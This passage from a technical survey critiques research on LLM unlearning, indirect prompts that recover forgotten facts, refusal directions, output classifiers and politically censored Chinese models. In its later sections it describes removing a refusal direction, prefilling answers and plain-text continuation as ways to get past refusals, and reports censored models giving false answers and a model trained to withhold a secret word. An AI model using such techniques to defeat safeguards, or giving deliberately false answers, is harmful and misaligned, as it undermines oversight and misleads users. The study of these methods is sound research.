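To and Le also tried plain gradient ascent, which ruined the models. Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on nine general benchmarks fell from 58% to 39%, and its ability to predict ordinary text collapsed. One reason is that the training has no natural stopping point, because the probability the model assigns to a passage can always get closer to zero.

A common remedy adds a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on a retain set. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark that uses invented authors, gives the loss that training minimises as

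loss = −*L*(forget set) + average KL(original ‖ current) over the retain set

*L* is the usual prediction error, so the minus sign rewards mistakes on the forget set. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the edited model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(token) × log[*p*(token) / *q*(token)]

The divergence is zero when the original and edited models assign the same probabilities. If the original gives one token 90% and another 10%, and the edited model gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The penalty protects only what the retain set covers. *TOFU* ranks this method among its weak baselines.

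Gradient ascent with a KL penalty pushes the model away from the books' text without specifying a replacement, while the Harry Potter method gives it a generic continuation to copy. This difference could affect how the model responds to indirect prompts. A study of how recall depends on the names in a prompt compared the two methods.

### Scoring a prompt by its connections

Shah and Le (2025), in *The Limits of Obliviate*, took their main idea from John Anderson's ACT‑R, a psychological theory in which human memory is a network of linked ideas and recalling one idea spreads activation to its neighbours. A person can fail to recall a memory that still exists because its activation or its links have weakened. Shah and Le suggest that unlearned knowledge behaves similarly, so a prompt that mentions many connected things might revive it. Hu joined them for the 2026 revision, *What the "Spotless"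 Mind Remembers*, which added a second subject, US senators, and a second unlearning method, gradient ascent with a KL penalty.

The researchers built a graph of 1,296 characters, places, objects and events from the Harry Potter books, linking any two that occur in the same chapter. A second graph covers 1,550 entities connected with senators. For each subject, they wrote 300 prompts and had GPT‑4 rewrite each one as an emotional appeal, a logical argument and an appeal to authority, for a total of 1,200 prompts per subject. They gave these to the same four models that To and Le used, before and after unlearning. Three OpenAI models then estimated how much of each response was factual.

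Their main measure of entanglement is the distance-weighted influence score, which adds up the entities in a prompt and gives less weight to those far from the subject's central figures, called anchors:

score = Σ (mentions of the entity) × 0.85^(links between it and the nearest anchor)

One of the paper's sparse prompts is "Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends during the battle." If Harry, Ron and Hermione are the anchors, Hermione, the only named entity, is zero links from an anchor, so the score is 0.85⁰ = 1. A richer version names all three friends, a spell, a house and a particular battle. If the last three are each one link from an anchor, it scores 3 + 3 × 0.85 = 5.55. The choice of anchors hardly matters. If Harry is the only anchor and every other entity is one link away, the scores are 0.85 and 5.25.

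Distance probably has little effect on the score in general. Harry appears in nearly every chapter, so nearly everything in the books is one link from him, unless the researchers removed weak links. Each mention then adds either 1 or 0.85, and the score is close to a count of names. This would explain why three of their other measures, based on link strength, frequency and density, have correlations of 0.97 or 0.98 with it. It also means that we can't learn much about spreading activation itself from the score. The graph describes the books, and Shah and Le acknowledge that they only assume it corresponds to the network's internals.

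The first version of the study reported that appeals to authority raised the factual share of responses from 14.8% to 24.5%. But those prompts also had influence scores 9.3 times as high, so the added names may have contributed more to the increase than the appeals to authority did.

### Weakened and reversed correlations

Before unlearning, the correlation between influence score and recall was between +0.39 and +0.51, so prompts with more connected names tended to bring out more facts. After the Harry Potter method, the correlation fell to between +0.16 and +0.33. After gradient ascent with the KL penalty, it was between −0.14 and −0.25, so prompts with more connected names tended to bring out fewer facts.

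The weaker positive correlation suggests that the Harry Potter method mainly suppressed the model's output. If the associations between characters are still there, more names should still help, though less than before. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) shows that such a result is possible, because small changes near a model's output can distort its test scores while leaving its internal features intact.

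A reversed correlation is harder to explain this way. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of passages full of the names of characters, places and spells by changing weights that those names share. A prompt with many of these names would depend more heavily on the damaged weights, so each extra name could make recall worse. But the knowledge may remain even if these associations are damaged. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* points out that gradient ascent doesn't undo the original training, and that even apparent success may come from redistributing knowledge.

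The two methods also differed in strength. On direct questions about Harry Potter, the Harry Potter method reduced recall by 18 to 27 percentage points, while gradient ascent reduced it by 34 to 42. For senators, the Harry Potter method reduced recall by only 5 and 8 points in the two largest models. The correlation might therefore fall and then reverse as suppression becomes stronger, whatever the method. Running each method at several strengths would test this. The correlations after unlearning are also small, and a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall.

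Fine-tuning the models on the Harry Potter books before unlearning may have helped gradient ascent. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on the data to be forgotten makes later forgetting smoother and preserves more of the model's other knowledge, while unlearning directly from a pretrained model was unstable.

*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) bases its metric on the model's circuits, the internal pathways behind its answers, instead of a graph of the text. The metric predicts which examples will be hard to unlearn, and its predictions hold across unlearning methods. The influence score, by contrast, can predict whether an extra name will help or hurt only if one knows how the developer did the unlearning.

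### Adding and removing names

A correlation might only reflect differences in what the prompts ask, so the researchers rewrote 100 low-scoring prompts to include more named entities and 100 high-scoring prompts to include fewer. The table shows average recall across both subjects, all four models and all framings.

| Prompts | Harry Potter method | Gradient ascent with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
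| Low score, unedited | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| The same prompts with names added | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| High score, unedited | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| The same prompts with names removed | 0.12 | 0.62 |

The edits had large effects, in opposite directions for the two methods, as expected from the correlations. Before accepting a rewrite, the researchers used an automatic similarity measure to check that it kept the prompt's meaning.

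The published examples raise doubts about that check. The richer version of the Hermione prompt supplies the name of the spell, Protego Totalum, along with the house and the battle. A model could repeat these details without remembering anything about the books. The judges rate what percentage of a response is "objectively verifiable", but their instructions include neither the original prompt nor a correct answer. A response that copied the prompt's names into plausible sentences could therefore score well. Some of the increase from 0.11 to 0.69 may come from knowledge that the names helped the model recall, but the experiment can't distinguish recall from repetition.

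Some of the added details are also wrong. One has Hermione casting Protego Totalum during the Battle of the Seven Potters, but in the books she casts it around a campsite. Another, in a rewritten prompt about senators, has Paul Wellstone voting against a Medicare bill in 2003, a year after he died. It is unclear what would count as a factual response to such a prompt.

Removing names can make a prompt too vague to test what a model knows. One prompt listed four characters in the Room of Requirement before their final confrontation with Voldemort. The edited version, "Several students gathered in a hidden room before the final battle," contains nothing that identifies Harry Potter. Even a model with perfect knowledge of the books might not mention them, so the fall from 0.74 to 0.12 is weak evidence about unlearning. Testing the same edits on the original models would show how much of the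 effect is unrelated to unlearning, but the study gives no such results.

More strangely, these vague prompts raised recall to 0.62 after unlearning by gradient ascent. Perhaps the names made the damaged model produce nonsense, and without them it wrote ordinary sentences, which the judges counted as factual whether or not they were about Harry Potter. If so, the 0.62 would measure coherence more than recall.

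The unedited prompts don't fit the reversed correlation either. After gradient ascent, high-scoring prompts had a recall of 0.37 and low-scoring ones 0.13, although with a negative correlation the low-scoring ones should have higher recall. Edited prompts had about the same recall as unedited ones with similar scores after the Harry Potter method (0.69 and 0.74, 0.12 and 0.11), but not after gradient ascent. In that case, prompts with added names had a recall of 0.04, while prompts that naturally contained many names had 0.37, so the number of names can't be all that matters.

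Pooling different framings could produce this contradiction. The researchers adjusted the scores for average differences between framings, at least in their breakdown by framing, whereas the table combines all framings. If appeals to authority had more names and higher recall, high-scoring prompts could have higher recall overall even though extra names reduced recall within each framing. But appeals to authority added only about 10 points to recall in the first version of the study, much less than the 24-point gap between 0.13 and 0.37.

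## Forgotten people and facts reached through descriptions and chains of facts

Suppose Elon Musk asks a developer to make a language model forget facts about him, and the developer trains the model until it no longer answers "Where was Elon Musk born?" If someone then asks for the birthplace of Tesla's CEO, without naming Musk, the model might still answer Pretoria if it can identify Tesla's CEO as Musk. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce multi-hop questions, which take two or more facts to answer. Each fact is a hop, and the entity that links two of them, here Musk, is the bridge entity.

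A chat model could answer this question with or without writing Musk's name. If it first writes "Tesla's CEO is Elon Musk", the name is now in its context, so the rest of the task resembles a direct prompt and suppression tied to the name can still work. If it identifies Musk only internally, that kind of suppression may not work.

### Identifying the person internally

Early evidence for the internal route came from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), which used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The study tested whether the description strengthened a model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder (the first hop), and whether stronger recall helped the model use what it knew about his mother (the second hop). For some types of relation, more than 80% of prompts showed both effects. On average,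 the evidence was substantial for the first hop but only moderate for the second, and only the first hop improved in larger models.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer.

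A correct answer alone is weak evidence that a model combined two facts, because it can learn that "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur together and skip Texas. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out such shortcuts by teaching models invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The models recalled each fact perfectly, but they did no better than chance when asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing out the steps. They could usually answer when they wrote the steps out. When only the first fact was invented and the second came from pretraining, Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of two-hop questions without written steps. It knew the second fact about 65% of the time, so it combined the two in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

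Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on small eight-layer models trained on invented facts. By the fifth layer, these models had identified the bridge entity, which links the two facts, and the later layers had to look up the second fact. This lookup succeeded if training had included other two-hop questions with the same second fact. If the fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance. When a question names the entity, the lower layers can find the answer, so the upper layers learn only to turn that answer into output.

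This suggests one way a forgotten fact could survive unlearning. If a large model can look up Musk's birthplace in its lower layers when the prompt names him, and in its upper layers when it must first identify him from a description, training on named questions might damage only the first lookup. Nobody has tested this directly. If so, descriptions would be most likely to bring back well-known facts, which appear in many combinations in the training text, and obscure facts may be unreachable through descriptions even before unlearning.

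Two-hop reasoning without written steps is still unreliable in models of moderate size. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested it with seven short sentences that contained all the birth years and links between people needed to answer. Models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, barely beat random guessing among three answers. Balesni and colleagues found signs that the gap in accuracy with and without written steps narrows in larger models.

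### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "A is B" may not be able to use the fact from B to A, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. If a model has only read that "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany", it may complete that sentence correctly and still fail to say who the ninth Chancellor was. Balesni and colleagues cite evidence of the curse in models pretrained on natural text and models fine-tuned on invented facts. When they trained models on documents that contained both linked facts, they kept the facts in logical order to avoid the reversal curse.

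If a model learns the two directions separately, it may also lose them separately. A forget set of sentences that begin "Elon Musk is" mainly trains the model to stop continuing from his name, and does much less to stop it from completing "The CEO of Tesla is". This is an inference from how models learn facts, and unlearning may work differently. For someone as famous as Musk, the training data contain both directions many times, so a developer who wants to block both should include both in the forget set.

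### Unlearning one link in a chain

Choi and colleagues measured how well unlearning single facts carried over to questions that link several facts. They took facts and questions from MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions built from Wikidata, and unlearned 5% of the single facts in two small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 3.5 Mini. Each question linked two to four facts, and most of the questions that the models should no longer have been able to answer contained one forgotten fact.

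Three unlearning methods ruined the models when used alone, so the useful results come from versions with extra training on a retain set. The table shows one of these versions, which uses negative preference optimisation (NPO). NPO trains a model to disfavour the forgotten answers and is more stable than gradient ascent. The scores are the percentage of questions for which the model's top prediction was correct.

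| Questions | Llama before | Llama after | Phi before | Phi after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten single facts | 99.2 | 66.8 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| Chains with a forgotten fact | 98.1 | 90.0 | 81.4 | 88.5 |
| Other single facts | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.7 | 73.3 |
| Other chains | 98.3 | 95.4 | 81.5 | 90.2 |

If every chain depended on one forgotten fact, accuracy on chains should have fallen in the same proportion as accuracy on the facts, to about 66% for Llama and 33% for Phi. It fell only to 90% for Llama and rose for Phi, probably because the extra training made Phi better at this kind of question. Phi's accuracy on unrelated chains rose by nearly the same amount, so unlearning seems to have had almost no effect on the chains.

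The scores are suspiciously high, though. A model that got 98% of multi-hop questions right would be far ahead of those in the two-hop studies, and Llama's written answers had an average overlap of only 29% with the reference answers, both before and after unlearning. The top-prediction score may therefore be an easy test. In a published example, the unlearned model wrote out its intermediate answer, so the leaks may not all have come through the internal route.

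Choi and colleagues' remedy, MUNCH, splits each question into single-hop questions and refuses to answer if the unlearned model assigns a low probability to any intermediate answer. This cut Llama's score on the affected chains to about 7%, while its score on other chains fell from 95.4% to 86.2%. But MUNCH gets the intermediate answers from the original model, so the developer has to keep a copy from before unlearning. The researchers acknowledge that MUNCH doesn't erase the knowledge from the weights.

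### Six ways to ask for the same fact

Chains are only one kind of indirect question. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built a benchmark with six kinds, based on MQuAKE and the Harry Potter books. Besides chains, it includes questions that use an alias, apply a general rule to a particular case, ask what two things have in common, rule out alternatives, or reason backwards from something that is false. One chain question asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. The researchers applied six unlearning methods to three models and scored each result as

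forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

A score of 100% means the model no longer answers any of the questions, and a negative score means its accuracy rose.

Chains were not consistently harder to suppress than direct questions. Forget quality was higher for chains in 8 of the 18 combinations of method and model, and lower in 10. For NPO on Llama 3.1 8B, it was 72% for direct questions and 61% for chains. By the same formula, Choi and colleagues' results for NPO on that model come to 33% and 8%. How much leaks through chains evidently depends a good deal on the questions and the strength of the unlearning.

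Other kinds of questions produced larger differences. Gradient ascent on Llama scored 72% on direct questions but 33% on questions that rule out alternatives. A method that shifts the model's attention away from important words in the forget set scored 6% on direct questions and −44% on backward reasoning, which means the model got better at backward reasoning after unlearning.

Some of these questions don't require the forgotten fact. In one backward-reasoning question, the model is told that all of Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic and that a certain person won't learn it, then asked what follows. A model that had never encountered Harry Potter could conclude that the person isn't Dumbledore's student. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can reason from its prompt, but is poor evidence that knowledge of the books survived.

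### Suppressing whatever represents the person

If a name, a nickname and a description all lead to the same internal representation of a person, suppressing that representation should block all three. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, tried this on eleven musical acts, including Taylor Swift, Eminem and Queen. Their method, ERUF, records activations while the model processes prompts about one act and prompts about other subjects. The act's signature is the difference between the averages:

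signature = mean(activations for the act) − mean(activations for other subjects)

Any activation *h* then has a part along the signature and a part perpendicular to it. If *v* is the signature scaled to length 1, the first part is (*v* · *h*)*v*. When this part is unusually large, ERUF weakens it and leaves the perpendicular part alone. It then trains a small set of additional weights to reproduce the model's answers under this suppression. The training also penalises the model directly for assigning probability to the act's name.

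The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B with 1,474 prompts, including direct requests, aliases, descriptions, clues and prompts in other languages. Overall, the rate at which the model produced information about the acts fell from 63.9% to 20.2%. With four other unlearning methods, the rate was between 54% and 75%.

However, a response could count as recovery without identifying anyone. It counted if it included at least 15% of a list of related keywords, or if the model gave related words a combined probability of at least 2%. A response that only repeated parts of the clue might therefore count. The table compares this measure with how often the response contained the act's name or an alias.

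| Prompt | Recovery before (%) | Recovery after (%) | Named before (%) | Named after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 77.1 | 12.9 | 61.4 | 1.4 |
| Alias | 88.9 | 22.5 | 57.8 | 7.9 |
| Relational clue | 79.0 | 15.5 | 37.9 | 9.1 |
| Masked name with context | 40.0 | 21.7 | 16.7 | 5.0 |
| Description | 69.7 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

Even the original model named the act in only 19% of its responses to descriptions, so most of its 70% recovery on these prompts came from keywords and probabilities. ERUF reduced naming, the stricter measure, by 98% for direct requests, 86% for aliases, 76% for clues and only 48% for descriptions, a pattern that the recovery rates don't show.

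A separate audit used only prompts without the act's full name. Across the 750 reported prompts, the rate of names and aliases in the responses fell from 31.1% to 7.0%. Some of these prompts hardly hide the target. One asks for trivia about "T. Swift", and a response that repeats the alias counts as a leak.

Mahmood and colleagues describe their results as evidence of a weaker representation, not irreversible deletion. ERUF also unintentionally suppressed some related musicians. On a smaller Llama model, it stopped all mentions of the acts' names, but the probability of words associated with them in the first ten tokens tripled after unlearning. The study had no comparison model that had never learned about the eleven acts, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 20% recovery such a model would produce from the same clues.

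### Losing focus on key words

Sometimes an unlearned answer returns even though the new prompt adds no further facts. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, traced this to the words on which a model bases its answer. They deleted one token at a time from a prompt and measured the effect on the answer's average log probability per token:

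contribution of a token = log *P*(answer | prompt) − log *P*(answer | prompt without the token)

Tokens with large positive contributions are the key tokens. One question was about the pay rise nurses in Scotland had accepted from April 2023. Before unlearning, the model output 6.5% and relied on words such as "rise" and "Scotland". Afterwards, it output 7% and no longer relied on those words.

The researchers repeated the comparison with six unlearning methods. On questions about news articles, the model kept roughly the same key tokens in 70% of cases where it still answered correctly, compared with 35% where it had forgotten the answer. For the Harry Potter books, the figures were 50% and 28%. They concluded that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on key words. But they identified the key tokens for whichever answer the model gave, and a different answer would depend on different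 words. The loss of focus might therefore be a result of the forgetting rather than its cause.

The recovery experiment is better evidence. Prompts that put more emphasis on the original key words brought back 51% of the forgotten answers about news and 31% of those about Harry Potter. The model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the emphasis had made the correct answers the model's default output again. Sampling several answers without the added emphasis recovered only 34% and 15%. The key words were already in the question, so repeating them could hardly have supplied an answer like "6.5%". That answer must have come mostly from the weights. This differs from the Harry Potter experiments in which researchers added new names to the prompts.

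Emphasis also recovered 54% of answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. That figure is much less informative because the researchers tried different combinations of key words for each question, and three random guesses among four options would include the right one 58% of the time. In Qian and colleagues' later tests, which allowed only one attempt, emphasis recovered from 0% to 95% of forgotten answers to direct questions, depending on the model and the unlearning method.

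### How much should go with a forgotten fact

Whether the model should still answer the question about Tesla's CEO depends on what Musk wanted it to forget. If he wanted it to forget only his birthplace, it should still say who runs Tesla but not where that person was born. If he wanted it to forget his connection with Tesla, it should still answer a question about his birthplace that uses his name. If he wanted it to forget him entirely, it should say neither who runs Tesla nor where Musk was born.

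Choi and colleagues require the model to forget every chain that contains a forgotten fact. They also put any fact used in more than two chains into the retain set, which avoids some of the hardest cases. They leave open how many hops forgetting should cover, and warn that trying to remove everything connected to a fact could be catastrophic because all knowledge may be connected. Mahmood and colleagues want the model to forget the whole person, so no identifying description should recover the forgotten knowledge.

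Qian and colleagues describe three other benchmarks, which differ in what a model should forget and what it should keep. FaithUn requires a model to forget paraphrases and chains that depend on the target fact, but to keep unrelated facts that happen to have the same answer. A method that made "Pretoria" improbable would fail, because the model could no longer say that other people were born there. GONE takes its facts from knowledge graphs and includes inverse questions. These test facts in the reverse direction, which unlearning might leave untouched because of the reversal curse. Eval-DU is the strictest about deduction, because it counts a fact as forgotten only if the model can't deduce it from the facts that remain. It uses 48 logical rules and 700 facts about 100 invented people.

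Suppose a model should forget that Ann is Ben's sister, but it has also learned that both are Clara's children. To pass Eval-DU, it would also have to forget that Ann is Clara's child or that Ben is. A model never trained on the fact that Ann is Ben's sister could still infer it from the other two facts, so Eval-DU requires more than removal as defined at the start of this report. That may be reasonable for a privacy request, since the model could reveal Ann's secret by either recalling or inferring it. It makes less sense as a test of whether the model retains the deleted sentence, because the model could have inferred the answer.

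Lucky guesses cause a similar problem, especially in chains that end in a broad category. Choi and colleagues asked for the continent of the country that Castres Olympique, a French rugby club, comes from. Before unlearning, Llama placed the club in the United Kingdom and still got the right answer, Europe. Lucky guesses are more likely in Qian and colleagues' random-sampling test, which counts a fact as recovered if any of five answers is correct. Someone choosing at random among six continents would succeed about 60% of the time. This could be one reason they often found multi-hop answers easier to recover than direct ones. The club's home town would be much harder to guess.

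## Chat models that refuse or deny what they know

A chat model can withhold a fact that nobody has tried to make it unlearn. Developers can train it to refuse a question or to give an approved answer instead, and neither requires removing the fact from the model. Some models answer a question correctly on one attempt and falsely on the next, which suggests the knowledge is still there.

### A direction for refusal

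Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal in many chat models depended largely on one direction in activation space. The direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, much like the signature ERUF computes for a musician. When the researchers removed the direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions too.

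This supports the view that refusal is behaviour added on top of knowledge. Removing a direction gives a model no new information about any subject, so any correct details in its unsafe answers must already have been in the weights. But unsafe answers can also be wrong, and counting refusals doesn't measure whether the answers are correct.

According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found families of directions that could each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal and leave the harmfulness signal in place, so a model may comply with a request that its activations represent as harmful.

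Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 sets of prompts that models decline, including harmful requests, tasks beyond a model's abilities, questions too vague to answer and harmless requests that look dangerous. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for missing details.

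Removing a direction had more specific effects. Without the one for safety refusals, the models almost stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. Safety refusals and these other refusals therefore seem to depend partly on different components.

Models that refuse harmful requests sometimes answer them when the subject is only implied. Refusing more often doesn't necessarily make a model more robust, either. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report preliminary tests of ten models, in which those that refused the most political requests weren't the hardest to get round.

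### Checking the answer and the conversation

An answer usually reveals more about its subject than the request did, and the whole conversation can reveal even more, as with the user who got ChatGPT to draw Mario in two steps. Developers therefore also use classifiers that check the model's output and the whole conversation.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested this kind of protection over thousands of hours of red teaming, in which people try to get past a system's safeguards. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that could get answers to most forbidden questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. The grading instructions counted synonyms and closely related concepts as well as exact words, so rewording alone couldn't hide a leak.

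Such a classifier needs more than a list of sensitive subjects. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open classifier for requests, is based on the observation that a category such as violence or self-harm covers both harmful requests and legitimate ones, including journalism, history and support for victims. Its rules state what to allow in each category as well as what to block. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a classifier that reads whole conversations and labels the user's intent separately from the content. Either label is enough to flag a conversation, so the classifier can flag a harmful answer even when the request looks innocent.

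These checks protect only the service that runs them, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without them. A classifier that detects forbidden content will also not flag an answer that omits the content or replaces it with something false.

### Chinese models and political questions

Chinese regulations require companies that offer generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared how models from China and elsewhere answered 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors.

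Liu and colleagues tested whether general caution could explain the extra refusals. They wrote requests about lawful, nonviolent political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Models developed in China refused substantially more often when the setting was China than when it was the United States or an invented place. These models could distinguish requests to criticise a policy from requests to organise people around it, but they refused some of both.

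*R1dacted* (2025) describes two forms of censorship in DeepSeek‑R1, a Chinese model that normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model stated the Chinese government's position when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, and refused to answer when asked about the significance of Tiananmen Square. In both cases it left its reasoning empty. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) gives an example in which shifting a censored model's activations along one internal direction restored the missing reasoning. After a moderate shift, the model reasoned about the request but still refused it.

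### Ninety questions about censored history

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (March 2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues measured how much such models still know. They had an OpenAI model write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Qwen3‑32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered each question five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions it answered least accurately, using 10 to tune their techniques and 90 for the test.

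The reference facts come from GPT‑4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that answers these questions freely. The researchers sampled 20 of its answers to each question and split them into single facts. They kept the facts that appeared at least three times and passed a check by a Google model, which left more than 1,500 facts. The Google model then scored every answer from the censored models for honesty, from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness. It also recorded which facts each answer mentioned and which it contradicted.

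The table shows average honesty scores for Qwen3‑32B and for Qwen3‑VL‑8B, a smaller model that can also read images.

| Class of technique | Qwen3‑32B | Qwen3‑VL‑8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 17.2 |
| General instruction to be truthful | 52.3 | 19.8 |
| Supplying the opening words of the answer | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format | 62.9 | 34.8 |
| Showing earlier truthful answers on other subjects | 66.1 | 25.8 |
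| Shifting activations towards truthfulness | 59.5 | 25.9 |
| Fine-tuning on honesty about other subjects | 52.0 | 40.2 |
| Uncensored reference (GPT‑4.1 mini) | 94.0 | 94.0 |

The smaller model got 26% of the reference facts right over ten ordinary answers to each question. After fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects, it got 73% right. The training examples didn't cover the censored topics, so they can't have taught the model those facts.

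The questions contain a little of their own answers. One asks what led to the detention of the dissident Liu Xiaobo in late 2008, and some of its reference facts partly repeat the question. But another is that the manifesto he helped draft was inspired by Czechoslovakia's Charter 77. A model that produces this detail must have retrieved it from memory.

Some techniques seem to work by disrupting the censorship, whether or not they encourage honesty. Putting examples of random chat before the question in the prompt also improved Qwen3‑32B's answers, though truthful examples helped more. Fine-tuning on a standard set of chat instructions had a similar effect. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that this fine-tuning may undo part of the censorship training.

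They also tested versions of both models without the refusal direction. These versions almost never refused, but they still gave false answers. In the smaller model, refusals fell from 18% of answers to under 1%, but the share of facts it contradicted over ten answers fell only from 44% to 38%. In the larger model, that share fell from 22% to 9%. False answers therefore seem to depend on something besides the refusal mechanism, at least in the smaller model.

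The two best techniques that work without access to a model's weights, having the model continue plain text and showing it truthful examples, also worked on much larger models. They raised DeepSeek‑R1's honesty score from 15 to 83 and 77, respectively. For Qwen3.5, the largest Qwen model in the study, the score rose from 27 to 76 and 51, respectively. No technique removed all the false answers from any of the models.

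### Censored models as judges of their own answers

The researchers also showed each Qwen3 model its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were accurate, unbiased and not evasive. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of false answers the model flagged and the share of truthful answers it accepted. Qwen3‑32B scored 86%, compared with 92% for GPT‑4.1 mini and 50% for guessing, so censorship did little to impair its ability to judge answers.

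The smaller model reached 83%, compared with 96% for GPT‑4.1 mini. It flagged nearly all the false answers but also 29% of the truthful ones. When the researchers instead asked it in a follow-up whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it scored 34%, worse than chance. A probe on its activations did about as well as the first method.

These results show that the models can recognise a censored answer. They are weaker evidence that the models know the missing facts, because the question covered bias and evasion as well as accuracy. A model could fail an answer full of official slogans because of its tone alone.

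### How the questions limit the result

The researchers' choice of questions affects all these scores. When they ranked the 960 questions, a refusal counted as 50 out of 100 for accuracy and a false answer as close to 0. The selection therefore favoured questions that Qwen3‑32B at least sometimes answered falsely over questions that it always refused. Casademunt and colleagues expect that removing the refusal direction would have lifted most of the censorship on the questions it always refused. The scores also don't measure how often these models give false answers to political questions in general.

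Most of the published example questions also name a person, place or event, although the question writer was told to use indirect references and euphemisms where possible. The study therefore varies how questions are framed, but not whether they name their subjects. It shows that a direct prompt can recover suppressed knowledge in the right setting, but it doesn't show whether an indirect prompt can.

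*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) also names its subjects, and compares how strongly a model favours true statements over false ones at up to four levels of provocation. After the neutral heading "Tiananmen Square events", a censored model favoured the true statement that the government deployed military forces against protesters, by a margin of 18.0. After "Tiananmen Square legacy", it favoured a false statement over the true one that China censors discussion of the massacre, by 17.6. The two true statements differ in content, so the heading alone may not explain the reversal.

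### Subjects shown without a name

A picture can present a subject without naming it. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can read images, seven of them from China. For 52 politically sensitive subjects, such as the Hong Kong activist Agnes Chow, they either named the subject and asked the models to introduce it, or showed an image and asked the models to describe it. Another model judged whether each answer was accurate and complete, and whether it advanced the Chinese government's official account.

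| Result (% of answers) | Subject named in text | Subject shown in an image |
|---|---|---|
| Official account | 36.5 | 9.8 |
| Refusal | 25.0 | 1.4 |
| Failed on accuracy or completeness | 86.0 | 94.4 |

The last row shows that nearly all the answers to images left out or misstated something important, so these answers don't show a recovery of suppressed knowledge. In most such failures across the study, the model described what was visible and left out the event. The first two rows suggest that the suppression depends on the name and that an image gets past it, but the requests also differed, because a description of a photograph needn't include any history.

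When the researchers reduced well-known images to silhouettes and repeated the request, a few answers still followed the official account. The silhouette of a photograph of the 1989 hunger strike produced 9 such answers out of 54, while silhouettes of a cat, a child and a formal portrait produced none. Some of the suppression therefore seems to be triggered by the subject itself, which would make it harder to avoid by leaving out the name.

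A more direct test would describe a censored event without giving its name, place or date, and compare the model's answers with those it gives when the event is named. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

### A model that hints at a word it never says

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built a model that gives clues about the target but withholds its name. This reverses the roles of an indirect prompt, in which the user gives the clues.

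Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google, on 300 conversations in which it gave hints about a secret word while the user tried to guess it. Another 150 examples taught it to refuse when a user demanded the word. They trained separate versions for "gold", "moon" and "flag". The secret word never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints. The hints for "gold" mentioned alchemists, Olympic victory and wedding rings.

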